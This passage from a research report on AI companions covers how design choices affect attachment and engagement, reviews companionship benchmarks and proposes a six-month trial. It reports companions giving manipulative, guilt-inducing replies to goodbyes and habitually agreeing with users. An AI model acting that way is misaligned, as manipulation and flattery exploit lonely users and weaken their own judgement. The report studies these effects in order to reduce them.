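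The UK, DeepMind and farewell studies offer no direct evidence on age limits, because all three recruited only adults. If an app bars everyone under 18, researchers could use the rule as a natural experiment and compare 17-year-olds who lose access with 18-year-olds who keep it, measuring merging in both groups before and after the change.

Some evidence suggests that the way a companion relationship ends affects how users feel afterwards. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, advance warning reduced feelings of loss. In the UK trial, 15.8% of people who said goodbye to the coldest model felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other strengths. Neither study reduced access gradually. Namvarpour and colleagues propose that companies give users emotional as well as technical support for leaving, control over what the companion remembers, and a way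 to move their data elsewhere. Portable data would spare Ruth a loss if her app closed, but it would also let Colin carry on as before with another company.

The table summarises the evidence on each choice. "Not shown" means that none of the studies above provides evidence of an effect.

| Design choice | Overlap | Attachment or dependence | Engagement or liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship-seeking style | Measured, but not in the main results | Increased | Increased, then partly faded |
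| Agreement with the user | Not shown | Increased in one study | Not shown |
| Memory | No difference over five days | Little or no difference | No difference |
| Voice instead of text | Not shown | Lower at first, but less so with heavy use | Not shown |
| Emotional topics | Not shown | Mixed: more reliance in one trial, but a tendency to less dependence in another | Increased, then faded |
| A visible body | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
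| Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Not shown | Not shown | Increased |
| Disagreement or a separate viewpoint | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Pointing to people, breaks, age limits | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Advance warning of an ending | Not shown | Less sense of loss | Not shown |

### Scoring models instead of people

A four-week trial of every new model would be slow and expensive. Benchmarks are quicker because they score a model's replies to a fixed set of messages. INTIMA, which Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite published in August 2025, is a benchmark of companionship behaviour. Kirk and colleagues cite it as evidence that widely available models often put building a relationship ahead of setting boundaries.

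Their own comparison of 100 models works in a similar way, with GPT-4.1 scoring each model's answers to 100 messages for relationship-seeking. Neither benchmark's published results cover models released in 2026, so they may be a poor guide to the models people use now.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean more attachment, either. In the UK trial, attachment increased up to a strength of 0.5 and was lower at 1, so people might not find the highest-scoring model the hardest to leave. A benchmark that scores single replies also misses habits like Colin's, which build up over many short conversations. Benchmarks are better suited to measuring specific behaviours that a company could stop. The audit of goodbyes is a good model, since a company could repeat it before each release and aim for Flourish's score of zero.

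### Would colder companions push lonely users away?

If companies make AI companions less warm, the loneliest users may leave, and they may have nobody else to talk to. The UK trial partly supports this worry. Relationship-avoiding models were much less engaging in the first session, and outside a paid study many people would never have tried a second. A lonely person might also move to an app with fewer safeguards.

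However, participants who stayed with the colder models gradually came to like them more and found them as helpful as the others. These participants also ended the month with about the same emotional and social health. But the sample was ordinary British adults, and the main results don't separate out lonely people. A near-zero average difference could hide a benefit of warmth for the small group who need it most.

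Many protective changes don't require coldness, though the objection is a good reason not to make companions as cold as possible. In the farewell experiment, the comparison reply was friendly and still let people leave. Colin's companion could be just as kind to him if, before giving advice, it asked what he had already decided. Developers would have to check that the kindness didn't make it start agreeing with him again, since the Oxford study suggests that training for warmth tends to increase agreement too.

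### A trial of overlap, loss of self and harm

None of the trials above reports overlap, loss of self and harm together. A trial that did could compare four versions of a companion, independently varying whether it simulates emotion and whether it goes along with the user or sometimes disagrees. Every version should let users leave without pressure, because it would be hard to justify subjecting participants to guilt-inducing goodbyes for six months.

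The trial could recruit adults who want to try a companion but haven't yet had one, with enough lonely people to analyse them separately. It would run as follows:

1. Before the first conversation, participants complete the circles, the original differentiation inventory, the self-concept clarity scale and the measures of the four harms.
2. Every month for six months, they repeat the circles and the harm measures and answer the reworded fusion items.
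3. After three and six months, they do the decision task, and the raters don't know which version they had.
4. At the end, the researchers ask for permission to analyse the conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* also waited until the end to ask, so that people wouldn't talk differently because they expected someone to read their chats.

The researchers should look in the logs for emotional deference, which *From Reliance to Overreliance* distinguishes from seeking comfort and from trusting advice. Ruth might show the other two, but probably not deference. The researchers could also use the logs to check whether the four versions behaved differently as designed, or whether users' messages had changed that behavior.

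Each comparison would use all the participants, half with a feature and half without it. The trial would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 on the circles, assuming a standard deviation of 1.5. Detecting a difference in harm would take more people, nearly 1,400 if 10% of one half failed the decision task and 15% of the other half did. About one in ten participants dropped out of the UK trial in four weeks, so a six-month trial should probably recruit at least 2,000.

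The researchers should decide in advance what each result would mean:

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Simulated emotion raises overlap but not loss of self or harm | Users are growing close as Ruth did, and companies have little reason to remove the warmth |
| Agreement raises loss of self and harm but not overlap | The circles miss the damage, and companies should change how companions agree |
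| One feature raises overlap, loss of self and harm | Merging may be part of how the feature does harm |
| Neither feature changes anything | The differences may have been too weak, or users' circumstances may matter more than these features |

Even the third result wouldn't prove that overlap caused the harm, because the trial would randomly assign features, not overlap. Constant agreement might make Colin feel closer to his companion and, separately, stop him from practising decisions. In that case, reducing his overlap but leaving the agreement in place wouldn't help him.
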